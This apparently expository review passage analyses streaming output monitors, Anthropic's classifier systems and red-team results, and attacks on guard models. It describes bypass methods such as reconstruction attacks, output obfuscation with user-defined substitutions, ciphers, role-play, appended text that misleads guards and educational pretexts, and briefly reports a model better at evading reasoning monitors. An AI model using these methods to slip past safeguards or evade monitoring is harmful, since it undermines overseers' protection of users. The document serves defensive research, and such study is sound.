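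The main timing test used 813 harmful answers, each labelled with the sentence where the harm begins. A flag counted as on time if it came before that sentence ended. "False alarms" in the table are the share of harmless answers flagged in a version of XSTest that includes answers as well as questions.

| Monitor, 8 billion parameters | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
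| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

StreamGuard missed fewer harmful answers without raising more false alarms, although the improvement is modest. The two monitors have different base models and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of forecasting. The labelled sentence was the first one in 91% of the answers, so the test contains few answers that turn harmful late. "On time" is also a generous measure, because a reader could see almost the whole harmful sentence before the flag.

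StreamGuard adds little delay. The guards that Kavumba and colleagues timed took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. The slowest took slightly less time than Llama-3-8B takes to generate one token, so a service could usually stop the answer before the next token appears.

### Waiting for the end of the sentence

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for a reliable judgement. Their monitor collects tokens in a buffer until the end of a sentence or similar unit, then judges the answer up to that point. The chatbot writes the next sentence during this check, but the user sees each sentence only after SentGuard has approved it.

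The bakery's chatbot might write "Certainly! Mix the butter with ground cardamom." The customer sees "Certainly!" while the second sentence is still in the buffer. If SentGuard flags that sentence, the customer never sees the secret, whereas the Streaming Content Monitor stopped the output one word too late.

SentGuard is a fine-tuned language model with four billion parameters. Its training data, StreamSafe, contains about 62,000 full and partial conversations in eight categories of harm. Each conversation has labels for what the answer has done so far, how strong the evidence of harm is, and whether the text is safe, uncertain or unsafe. The model first learned from full answers, then from a mixture of full and partial ones. Yu and colleagues cut many of the partial answers off near the first harmful sentence, where the correct label changes.

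On WildGuardTest, a collection of prompts and answers, the full system flagged 88.7% of harmful answers within two sentences, while a version without the partial answers flagged 61.3%. The next table compares SentGuard with other guards on five test sets, one of them from StreamSafe. The figures are unweighted averages across the test sets. "False alarms" are harmless answers that a guard flagged at any point.

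| Guard | Within 1 sentence | Within 2 sentences | Within 6 sentences | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B for finished answers | 69.7% | 77.9% | 92.6% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream | 55.0% | 69.6% | 88.0% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5, without special training | 54.2% | 66.3% | 90.5% | 17.8% |
| SentGuard | 80.1% | 90.5% | 97.4% | 7.4% |

The rates behind these averages varied by dataset. SentGuard's false-alarm rate was 4.5% on WildGuardTest but 15.2% on Safe-RLHF. The guard built for finished answers flagged 45.4% of the harmless answers in StreamSafe, which is further evidence that such guards misclassify partial text.

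These detection rates count sentences from the start of the answer, not from the start of the harm. A guard that flags a harmless first sentence because the request looks dangerous gets full credit if the answer later turns harmful. SentGuard's low false-alarm rates limit how often it can be doing this, but the test can't distinguish a good forecast from a reaction to the request. StreamGuard's test has the same ambiguity because a flag before the labelled sentence also counts as on time.

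Checking takes about 36 milliseconds per sentence. Yu and colleagues calculated the delay by replaying recorded answers, which averaged 160 tokens in 16 short pieces. If the chatbot waited for every check, the checks would add 576 milliseconds to the whole answer. With the buffer, they added only 36 milliseconds at writing speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, because all but the last check ran while the chatbot was writing. At 320 tokens per second, they added 102.5 milliseconds.

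The user also sees nothing until the first piece has been written and checked. At 40 tokens per second, writing ten tokens takes 250 milliseconds and checking them takes another 36, so the first words appear after nearly 0.3 seconds. That is far shorter than the wait for a complete answer, but a long first sentence would increase the delay.

### Reasoning before blocking

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) checks suspicious answers a second time. The smallest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, with 0.6 billion parameters, does the first check. When it flags a token, a second copy with extra training summarises what will probably come next, reasons about the text and classifies it. FreoStream blocks the answer only if both models classify it as unsafe.

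If the bakery's chatbot has written "The secret of our lemon cake is", the guard might flag "secret". The second copy could predict either that the chatbot will name the ingredient or that it will decline. If it predicts a refusal, it would overrule the flag and let the reply continue.

The researchers trained this copy on 6,240 answers that a larger guard had flagged at some point, rightly or wrongly. GPT-4o read the text before each flag and summarised a likely continuation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the summary with the text that followed, and the researchers discarded poor matches. GPT-4o then wrote an explanation that had to agree with the known label. The copy learns from one predicted continuation and a written explanation, whereas StreamGuard learns from a score averaged over 16 continuations.

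Wang, Shen and colleagues also retrained the first guard. They computed two gradients, which are directions for changing the model's weights: g_r from the reasoning examples and g_s from labels that the larger guard had given to single tokens. They kept only the part of g_r that lies along g_s. With their settings, and leaving out a tiny constant, the update is:

update = g_s + c × g_s = (1 + c) × g_s, where c = (g_r · g_s) / |g_s|²

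The reasoning examples can therefore change the size of each training step, or reverse it if c is below −1, but they can't add a new direction. Much of the improvement in the first guard may come simply from more training on the token labels. The experiments don't settle this, because they only compare results with and without the full procedure.

The researchers tested FreoStream on answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, with GPT-5 as the judge. The rates are averages over four attacks and four sets of harmless but sensitive requests.

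| Monitor | GPT-4o, attack success | GPT-4o, over-refusal | DeepSeek-R1, attack success | DeepSeek-R1, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B | 17.2% | 28.4% | 8.6% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 24.0% | 11.4% | 15.9% | 11.3% |
| FreoStream without reasoning | 12.0% | 28.7% | 6.5% | 20.9% |
| FreoStream | 12.5% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 9.4% |

In FreoStream's strongest result, the reasoning step cut over-refusal by half or more with almost no change in attack success. Over-refusal is the main weakness of guards that judge one token at a time.

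The evidence about attacks is weaker because two of the four test attacks, ReNeLLM and DeepInception, also supplied training examples. Some of those examples used requests from AdvBench, the source of the test requests. But the attack success rate also fell on the two attacks not used in training. On GPT-4o, it fell from 4.0% to 2.3% for one and from 36.3% to 27.4% for the other. One of the four over-refusal test sets comes from OR-Bench, which also supplied harmless training examples, but over-refusal fell sharply on the other three too.

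In one example in the paper, the first guard flagged an answer about constructing a fraud scenario for educational purposes, and the second copy overruled it because of that purpose. That may have been correct, but attackers also claim educational purposes, and Wertheizer and colleagues found that this pretext often gets past guard models.

FreoStream's total running time was close to that of the original guard, because the reasoning runs while the chatbot keeps writing. But the explanation can be up to 1,024 tokens long. If a verdict took two seconds, a chatbot writing 40 tokens per second would produce another 80 tokens before it arrived, and the service would have to hold them back or risk showing them.

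### Which results are comparable

StreamGuard and SentGuard share one test that is similar enough to compare, the false-alarm rate on harmless answers from XSTest. Kavumba and colleagues measured 4.5% for the largest StreamGuard, and Yu and colleagues measured 4.6% for SentGuard. But for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, which appears in both papers, Kavumba and colleagues measured 4.6% or 5.4%, depending on its setting, while Yu and colleagues measured 3.8%. The test procedures therefore matter more than the 0.1-point difference between the two new monitors.

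Other tests differ more than they appear to. Both papers use the Safe-RLHF test set, but the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard for finished answers reached an F1 of at most 70.5 in one and 93.2 in the other, so the data or labels must differ. SafeProbing and FreoStream were both tested on ReNeLLM versions of AdvBench requests, but with different chatbots and judges. Wang, Shen and colleagues also removed plain refusals before testing, which raises the attack success rate compared with a test that counts every attempt.

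## Output checks in deployed systems, 2025 and 2026

Researchers tested SafeProbing, StreamGuard and similar monitors on ready-made attacks and recorded answers. Anthropic has also paid people to break its output checks and measured how often the checks would interrupt ordinary customers. It published the first generation of its system, Constitutional Classifiers, in January 2025 and the second in January 2026. Both focus on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

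### Written rules and two classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are attack strategies that each work on most harmful requests in a domain. They reason that a novice who wants to make a weapon needs detailed, correct answers at many steps and usually can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. An attack that works on one question in ten is therefore much less dangerous than one that works on nearly all.

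The system starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what content to block and what to allow. In the example from Anthropic's announcement, the rules allow a recipe for mustard but forbid one for mustard gas. The bakery's rules might forbid revealing the ingredients of its lemon cake but allow prices, allergy advice and other cake recipes. Sharma and colleagues consider the list of allowed content essential for limiting over-refusal.

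Language models generate training examples from the rules. A model without refusal training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Other programs translate the examples, reword them, or put them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a language model generates more attacks. The researchers also added harmless requests from contractors. When a new threat appears, the company can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

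Sharma and colleagues trained two language models on this material. The input classifier reads the prompt before Claude answers. The output classifier reads only the answer. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Because the output classifier doesn't read the prompt, the input classifier was also trained to block prompts that set up a code or ask for an answer that nobody could understand without the prompt.

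The output classifier learns by minimising this loss:

L = λ × L_text + sum over t from 1 to T of penalty(label, p_t)

where T is the number of tokens and p_t is the estimate after token t. The penalty is −log(p_t) for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_t) for a harmless one. L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting text, which keeps the classifier from changing too much, and λ sets its weight. Every token gets the label of the finished answer, so the classifier learns to forecast expected harm.

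The estimate p_t combines the classifier's latest score s_t with its highest score so far:

p_t = (1 − ω) × s_t + ω × max(s_1, …, s_t)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during the first three-quarters of training. Suppose the score reaches 0.8 when the bakery's chatbot names the cardamom, then falls to 0.3 as the reply ends with "Enjoy your cake". With ω = 0, the training penalises the classifier for the low score at the end, although a service with a threshold of 0.7 would have stopped the reply much earlier. With ω = 1, the estimate stays at 0.8, the highest score so far. This matches how the service uses the classifier, but using the highest score alone throughout training gives a training signal to only one token and can make training unstable, so ω is raised gradually to avoid this.

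### Thousands of hours of attacks

The first version protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To test it, Anthropic ran a red-teaming programme, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 took an active part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report for a single strategy that would get answers to ten questions about weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The widely quoted "3,000 hours" comes from the lower end of this range.

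None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. To count as a success, an answer needed only half the rubric score of an unguarded model's answer. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the best report succeeded on five questions, and the best participant succeeded on six across all their reports.

This version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real service. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a usable version would resist jailbreaks.

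A streaming monitor protects users only if the software around it stops the text in time. One report seemed at first to show a complete break of the system, but the output classifier had flagged the response. A programming error then let up to 128 more tokens reach the user, enough for a short cake recipe.

The most successful participants either reworded the questions until they seemed harmless or got Claude to write very long answers, which scored rubric points because of their length. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest. If so, the system did better than the counts show, but the rubric was a rather poor measure of what an attacker could use.

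To see how much each part contributed, the researchers tried a random tenth of the participants' prompts on several versions of the system.

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without refusal training | About 16% |
| Model with refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first rate is low, probably because participants had changed the meaning of many questions to get past the safeguards. The input classifier stopped most of the remaining attacks, and the output classifier stopped about three-quarters of those the input classifier missed. The comparison adds the output classifier last, so it can't show how many attacks that classifier would have stopped alone.

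Sharma and colleagues also estimate how much the system would hinder someone who needs help with many steps. They assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful participant. If ten steps are independent, the chance of ten detailed answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They describe the model as illustrative, and its weak point is the assumption of independence, because the danger of a universal jailbreak is that it makes all the answers succeed together.

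### A cheaper version and a public challenge

To make the system usable, the researchers expanded the list of allowed content, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested this version with rules about chemical weapons only. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including some designed to get past classifiers. The attack success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them, and the classifiers remained effective against techniques absent from their training data. No single technique worked on all ten test questions.

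The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. This increase of about 19 refusals is too small to rule out chance. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also raised compute use by 23.7%. Classifiers built with the same methods but the broader rules on all four kinds of weapon falsely flagged about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, so the 0.38-point figure applies only to a system with a narrower task.

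Anthropic then invited the public to attack a guarded Claude from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. For five days nobody got through all eight questions. Four people did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Another came close, but had to supply parts of the last answer in the prompt. (In a 2026 summary, Anthropic attributes the universal jailbreak to its "bug bounty program", but the paid programme of 2024–25 had found none.)

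The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while a real service could investigate users who were repeatedly flagged and fix the weaknesses those users found. Even so, the universal jailbreak showed that the system could not withstand every such attack.

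The successful techniques included ciphers, role-play and harmless substitutes for sensitive words. Ciphers and substitutes work because the output classifier cannot read the prompt.

### Two ways around the first system

Further testing confirmed this problem and revealed another. Cunningham and colleagues describe two classes of attack that defeated the first system. In one, the reconstruction attack, the user splits a request into pieces, scatters them through a long, harmless context, and has the model reassemble them. The input classifier may not flag the separate pieces.

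In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer. Some disguises, such as a standard encoding, are readable without the prompt, but others are not. Suppose a bakery's chatbot must keep a recipe secret, and a customer tells it to call cardamom "sunshine". The chatbot writes "Add a spoonful of sunshine to the butter", and the customer learns that the recipe uses cardamom, but an output classifier that reads only this sentence finds no secret. Output checks lose their main advantage over prompt filters if the prompt can change what the words of the answer mean.

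These attacks also make the model less capable, because it has to decode the request and disguise the answer while solving the problem. In the tests on Claude Opus 4 mentioned earlier, accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Random guessing among the four options would score 25% on average, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second about half.

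The second result is more worrying because an attacker who loses half of the model's skill may still get useful help. The difference between the two attacks also suggests that other attacks could reduce the model's skill even less. Neither attack used a disguise that depends on the prompt, so the loss of skill from that kind of attack could be different.

### Reading both sides of the exchange

An exchange classifier is a guard model that judges the answer together with the prompt that produced it. Anthropic's exchange classifier judges the prompt alone first, then checks the answer in small batches of tokens as Claude writes it. In the bakery example, an exchange classifier would read the customer's definition of "sunshine" as well as the chatbot's sentence. It can also help against reconstruction attacks, because the hidden request often appears in the answer when the model starts assembling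 the pieces.

The researchers found that their existing input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges, so they used it as the exchange classifier without special training and removed the separate output classifier. The new system needed about 50% more computation than their version of the old one, because the exchange classifier had to be large enough to understand the prompt and had to check every answer.

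Paid testers then attacked both systems, this time with eight questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got harmful answers to more than five of the eight. The testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, by the testers' own estimates. One attack on the new system also worked on all eight and took 100 hours to find.

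### Checking everything cheaply and a little carefully

Most exchanges are harmless, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computing. A cascade sends every exchange through a small classifier and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. The average cost per exchange is:

cost = c_1 + e × c_2

where c_1 and c_2 are the costs of the two classifiers and e is the share of exchanges that reach the second. In Anthropic's cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second. If c_2 is 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage therefore accounts for about 77% of the cost, as Cunningham and colleagues report.

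The first classifier can raise many false alarms, because a false alarm only triggers a second check. Its misses matter more, since the second classifier never receives an attack that the first lets through:

P(block) = P(first flags) × P(second flags, given that the first did)

If the first classifier flags 98% of attacks and the second flags 95% of those, the cascade blocks about 93% of all attacks. The researchers therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

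Together with newer classifiers and more efficient software, the cascade cut the cost of the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4. Testers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as before. None of their attacks got answers to all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would give. But expert attackers outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. (The British and American government AI institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI also tested versions of Anthropic's system.)

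Those experts' results are a reason not to conclude too much from the programme's record. A reward of up to $35,000 attracts skilled people, but a determined attacker might put in more effort than they do.

### The probe

The final system replaces the small first classifier with a probe that reads Claude's own activations. Claude has to compute these anyway, so the probe adds only a weighted sum per token:

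z_t = W · ψ_t + b

Here ψ_t contains the activations from all the model's layers at token t, and training sets the weights W and the constant b. A high z_t indicates harm. Cunningham and colleagues use Google's open Gemma 3 models to show how much less computation a probe takes than a separate guard model. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a guard model with four billion parameters would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

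The 16-token average mentioned earlier prevents false alarms from single odd tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

Suppose the bakery's chatbot writes "There's no secret to our opening hours". The word "secret" scores 8, and the 15 tokens before it score −3 each. Without averaging, the probe would give a 99.97% probability of harm at that word. The average over all 16 tokens is −2.3, which corresponds to 9%. In a real leak, several tokens in a row would score high. If each scored 8, the average would rise above zero at the fifth, so the smoothing delays the alarm by a few tokens.

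In use, the program replaces the 16-token average with a running average. It blends each new score into the previous average, so it needs to store only one number.

Written out, the weighted training loss described earlier is:

L = sum over t of w_t × penalty(label, σ(z̄_t))

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / sum over all positions j of exp(z̄_j / τ)

The function σ converts an average into a probability, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest averages. A very large τ would weight all positions equally, and Anthropic used τ = 1. For the averages −3, −2 and 4 from the earlier example, the weighted loss is about 0.03 if the answer is harmful and about 4.0 if it is harmless. With equal weights, the loss for a harmful answer would be 1.73.

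On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the small classifier from the cascade and almost as well as the larger one, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. It did worse when it used fewer of the model's layers.

The probe tends to make different mistakes from the larger classifier, so combining them worked better than using either alone. The researchers chose the best weighting for each combination on the same data they used to test it, which makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it would be on new attacks. This bias is probably small, because an even split was close to the best weighting.

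In the final system, the probe watches every exchange and sends about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier. The program then combines their scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe scores an exchange 3 and the classifier scores it −4, the combined score is −0.15. This is below a threshold of zero (an invented value), so the reply would continue. The probe uses almost no compute, so the compute formula gives about 0.055 for this system, roughly one-eighth of the cascade's 0.43. This matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic estimates that the safeguards would add roughly 1% to the compute used by Claude Opus 4.

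Anthropic also argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's answer more easily than its internal activations. The tests can't settle this because the testers had no access to the activations.

### How strong the red-team results are

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries. It took 30 hours to find. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak. The table compares the four systems, including how much computation the safeguards use relative to the old system.

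| System | Protected model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, rebuilt | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150% |
| Cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% |
| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% |

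The rates fall, but they are based on very few discoveries. If the old system and the exchange classifier were equally easy to break, and the 15 vulnerabilities were distributed at random across their combined queries, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer about 25% of the time. The same calculation gives about 11% for the cascade's result and 15% for the final system's. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance would produce so few in just under 5% of cases. This is fair evidence that reading the whole exchange helps. There is almost no evidence about which of the three newer systems is safest, since one more discovery would have doubled the final system's rate.

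Even that calculation assumes that the discoveries were independent. A skilled tester who finds one weakness may well find a second that resembles it, which would weaken the evidence.

The systems also protected three different models. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much for the first comparison, because the earlier work had found that the classifiers largely determine the whole system's robustness. Before testing the cascade and the final system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with their rubrics, and increased the rewards for universal attacks. The samples and larger rewards should have made discoveries more likely, but the new questions could have made them more or less likely.

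Discoveries per query are also hard to compare across the systems, because testers of the first two spent credits on their queries, while testers of the last two had free access. Testers who don't have to save credits may send more queries per discovery, which would lower the rate even if the system were no safer. Hours of work would be a useful second measure, but testers report their own discovery times, which vary widely. The average time to find a high-risk vulnerability in the cascade was 33 hours.

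### Blocked exchanges per million

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in "shadow" mode, recording its decisions without applying them. It would have blocked 0.05% of queries. Anthropic compares this with the 0.38% of the first generation:

1,000,000 × 0.0038 = 3,800

1,000,000 × 0.0005 = 500

The difference is 3,300 fewer blocked exchanges per million, which leaves 500. Some of those may be real attacks, though probably few. If ten exchanges in every million were attacks and the system caught all of them, the other 490 blocks would still affect harmless users.

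The comparison makes the new design look better than it is. The 0.38% figure is the increase in refusals in a small sample of conversations, while the 0.05% figure is the share of queries blocked over a month. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old system for their own tests, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The final system blocks about a third less than that, but slightly more than the exchange classifier (0.038%) and the cascade (0.036%). Its clear advantage over those two is that it uses less compute.

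### What the developers said in late 2026

By mid-2026, Anthropic was using much more cautious settings for its most capable models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* draws on the two Constitutional Classifiers papers to explain the filters on Claude Fable 5. When its author asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the filters switched him to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The same question worked normally a short time later.

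The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimates very roughly that these safeguards react to 5% of ordinary queries. The safeguards also cover cybersecurity and the development of advanced AI, and switching to a weaker model is less disruptive than refusing. Still, 5% is a hundred times the rate that Anthropic measured for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the low rate in the 2026 paper doesn't apply to every model that uses classifiers. In a later review, *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz puts that model's trigger rate 85% below Fable's, partly because its filters permit more kinds of security work.

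The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's 1 September report on the new model, warns that the model's classifiers will still block some harmless and borderline uses. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Approved users can access the same underlying model with looser safeguards as Claude Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, describes a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while the company works on false alarms. Both cards report no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak, which does not rule out less serious ones. Neither card covers Anthropic's newest model, because PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* mentions Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

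OpenAI has also used a cascade. Cunningham and colleagues quote its 2025 system card for GPT-5, which describes a fast first classifier that checks whether content is related to biology and, if so, passes it to a second check that uses more compute. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of a jailbreak instead of a topic. A topic filter is easier to build, but it also sends harmless biology content, such as students' homework, to the second stage.

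SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives some outside evidence on OpenAI's current safeguards. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested several versions of the model before its release in November. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Every version with the full production safeguards refused throughout. The classifiers therefore probably made up for a weakness in the model's own refusals, but the results don't show whether they acted on the prompt or the answer.

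In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the models' refusal boundaries after finding that their resistance to jailbreaks had declined.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) describes four layers of protection and says that the company monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external uses. The monitors read a model's reasoning and actions, mainly to catch mistakes and unsafe behaviour by the model itself. Jailbreaks by users are a different problem, but some of this monitoring could detect them too.

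Google says most explicitly that it can stop a conversation in progress. According to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian news report from October 2026, the model has three real-time protections against jailbreaks. The first analyses the request and the conversation around it. The second uses internal components to detect dangerous inputs that look harmless. The third continuously monitors the model's reasoning and can interrupt a conversation that becomes problematic. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that a later model, Gemini 4 Carbon, builds on the same safeguards.

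A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can act before any of the answer appears, which would avoid the leaks that occur when the answer is checked as it is written. This approach depends on the model writing down what it is about to do. Caution is warranted because Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some of OpenAI's own tests.

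## Attacks on the checker and limits of filtering, 2023 to 2026

Most of the checkers described so far are language models, so the text they read can mislead them. Training can fix particular weaknesses of this kind, but there are several mathematical arguments that filtering can never be complete. How much that matters depends on how hard it is for an attacker to find a gap.

### Guards that judge the wrong text

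*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) showed that text added to a harmful request can lead a guard model to judge something other than the request. All five guards in the October study's benchmark were vulnerable. Kanwat tested a repair mainly on Shieldstral, a small open guard from Mistral. The study measured the bypass rate, the share of harmful requests that a guard flags on their own but labels safe once the attacker has added text. The rate was 75.0% for the unmodified Shieldstral.

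One repair puts special markers around the text that the guard has to judge. Users can't produce these markers, so the guard could in principle identify exactly where that text begins and ends. The markers alone did not help, because Shieldstral had not been trained to interpret them. The bypass rate with them was 76.8%.

Training worked much better. Kanwat generated attacked texts whose parts were known, then had the original guard score each whole text c and each of its parts s_1 to s_k separately. The new guard learned to match the highest score:

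target(c) = max( f(c), f(s_1), …, f(s_k) )

where f is the original guard's score. Suppose the bakery's guard gives a request for the secret recipe 0.97 and a question about opening hours 0.02, but gives the two together only 0.30. The target for the combined text is 0.97, so adding the harmless question no longer helps the attacker. A training run took about 17 minutes on one graphics card.

Like XSTest, OR-Bench-Hard is a set of harmless requests that guards tend to flag. The last column of the table gives the results of an adaptive attack on 50 requests.

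| Version of Shieldstral | Bypass rate | OR-Bench-Hard flagged | XSTest flagged | Adaptive search succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.0% | 51.5% | 6.7% | 50 of 50 |
| Markers only | 76.8% | 52.8% | 8.0% | Not reported |
| Training only (two runs) | 0.8–1.6% | 52.0–54.3% | 2.7–5.3% | 47 of 50 |
| Markers and training | 0.9% | 51.8% | 4.0% | 34 of 50 |

Training stopped nearly all attacks of this kind from the families tested, including families left out of the training data. All the families tested put the added text after the request. Over-refusal rose only slightly, but the test sets were too small to rule out a rise of several percentage points. On Llama Guard 3, the same training cut the bypass rate from 82.0% to 2.5%, but the false positive rate on harmless texts with similar additions rose from 2.4% to 22.5%.

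A cruder fix, which blocks any text that matches a fixed list of patterns, still let through 23.2% of the attacks and flagged 58.6% of a set of harmless texts that looked similar.

The training target matters too. Kanwat also trained a version to match the original guard's score for the unattacked text alone. This reduced the bypass rate to 2.1%, but the guard flagged only 0.8% of cases where harmful text was added to harmless text. The version trained on the highest score flagged all of them.

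Neither version became better at recognising harm in general. Shieldstral flagged only about 47% of harmful texts both before and after the repair, and the bypass rate excludes the texts it missed.

The adaptive search could query the guard up to 300 times per request and used the guard's scores to improve its attempts. It succeeded on 47 of 50 requests against the trained guard, mostly with arrangements that were rare in training. On 26 of those 47, a search that added only ordinary harmless text also succeeded, so part of the weakness is unrelated to the original attack. Adding the markers reduced the adaptive search's successes from 47 to 34. This was the only test in which the markers clearly helped, and it compared only one training run with markers to one without. A version of GCG with access to the guard's internals succeeded on all 20 requests against the trained guard without markers.

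A real service can hide the guard's score and internals, which would make these searches harder. Kanwat also measured only the guard's verdict, and an attacker would still have to get the chatbot to comply. Even so, Kanwat advises against acting on a guard's verdict alone.

These experiments tested requests, which attackers write themselves. An output check that reads only the answer is less exposed to this kind of attack, but an exchange classifier also reads the attacker's prompt. Kanwat did not test Anthropic's classifiers, which may resist such attacks much better than small open guards do.

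### Judging what a text means

A repaired guard may have other weaknesses, and some researchers have tried to prove that no repair can remove them all. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins by applying Rice's theorem (1953) to filters that check computer code. The theorem shows that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a given way. A filter therefore can't recognise all malware without making mistakes.

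*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) applies the same reasoning to guardrails for AI agents, which can run programs. It concludes that no guardrail can block every dangerous program and nothing else. A guardrail could still catch every dangerous program by blocking all programs. The theorem doesn't give a rate for missed harm or over-refusal. As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, it also doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited.

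Their other proof covers answers of limited length. Suppose a filter permits some answers and forbids others. Take any permitted answer a and any forbidden answer b. Some reversible code g turns b into a:

g(b) = a

If the user might know a code that turns a forbidden answer into a permitted one, a filter based on meaning has to forbid the permitted answer too. If a bakery's cake recipe is forbidden, for example, even "We open at nine" could be the recipe in code. The same argument applies to every permitted answer, so the filter must forbid everything or permit everything.

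This proof makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the model can apply any code the user describes, but disguising an answer made Claude noticeably less accurate in Anthropic's tests. The second is that the filter doesn't know the code, but an exchange classifier can read the prompt in which the user describes the code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the proof doesn't cover filters that read both the prompt and the answer. They also didn't consider methods that read a model's internals.

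The proof also treats any possible disguise as a reason to forbid an answer, whereas a practical filter can consider how likely the disguise is. To write a codebook that paired "We open at nine" with the recipe, a customer would already need the recipe, and so wouldn't need the chatbot. Attackers who don't know the answer need a more general code, which often produces text that looks odd enough to block. The proof therefore shows that a disguise can exist, but not that an attacker can find one that the model handles well and the filter misses.

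### Harmless parts that combine into harm

Reading both sides of an exchange doesn't solve another problem that Glukhov and colleagues describe. They write a forbidden text w as a structure S filled with permitted parts:

w = S(e_1, e_2, …, e_n)

A customer could ask in three separate chats how much flour a lemon cake usually needs, which spices go well with lemon, and how hot the oven should be. Each answer is harmless, so a filter that checks one chat at a time has no basis for blocking any of them. Someone who can bake could combine the answers into a decent recipe.

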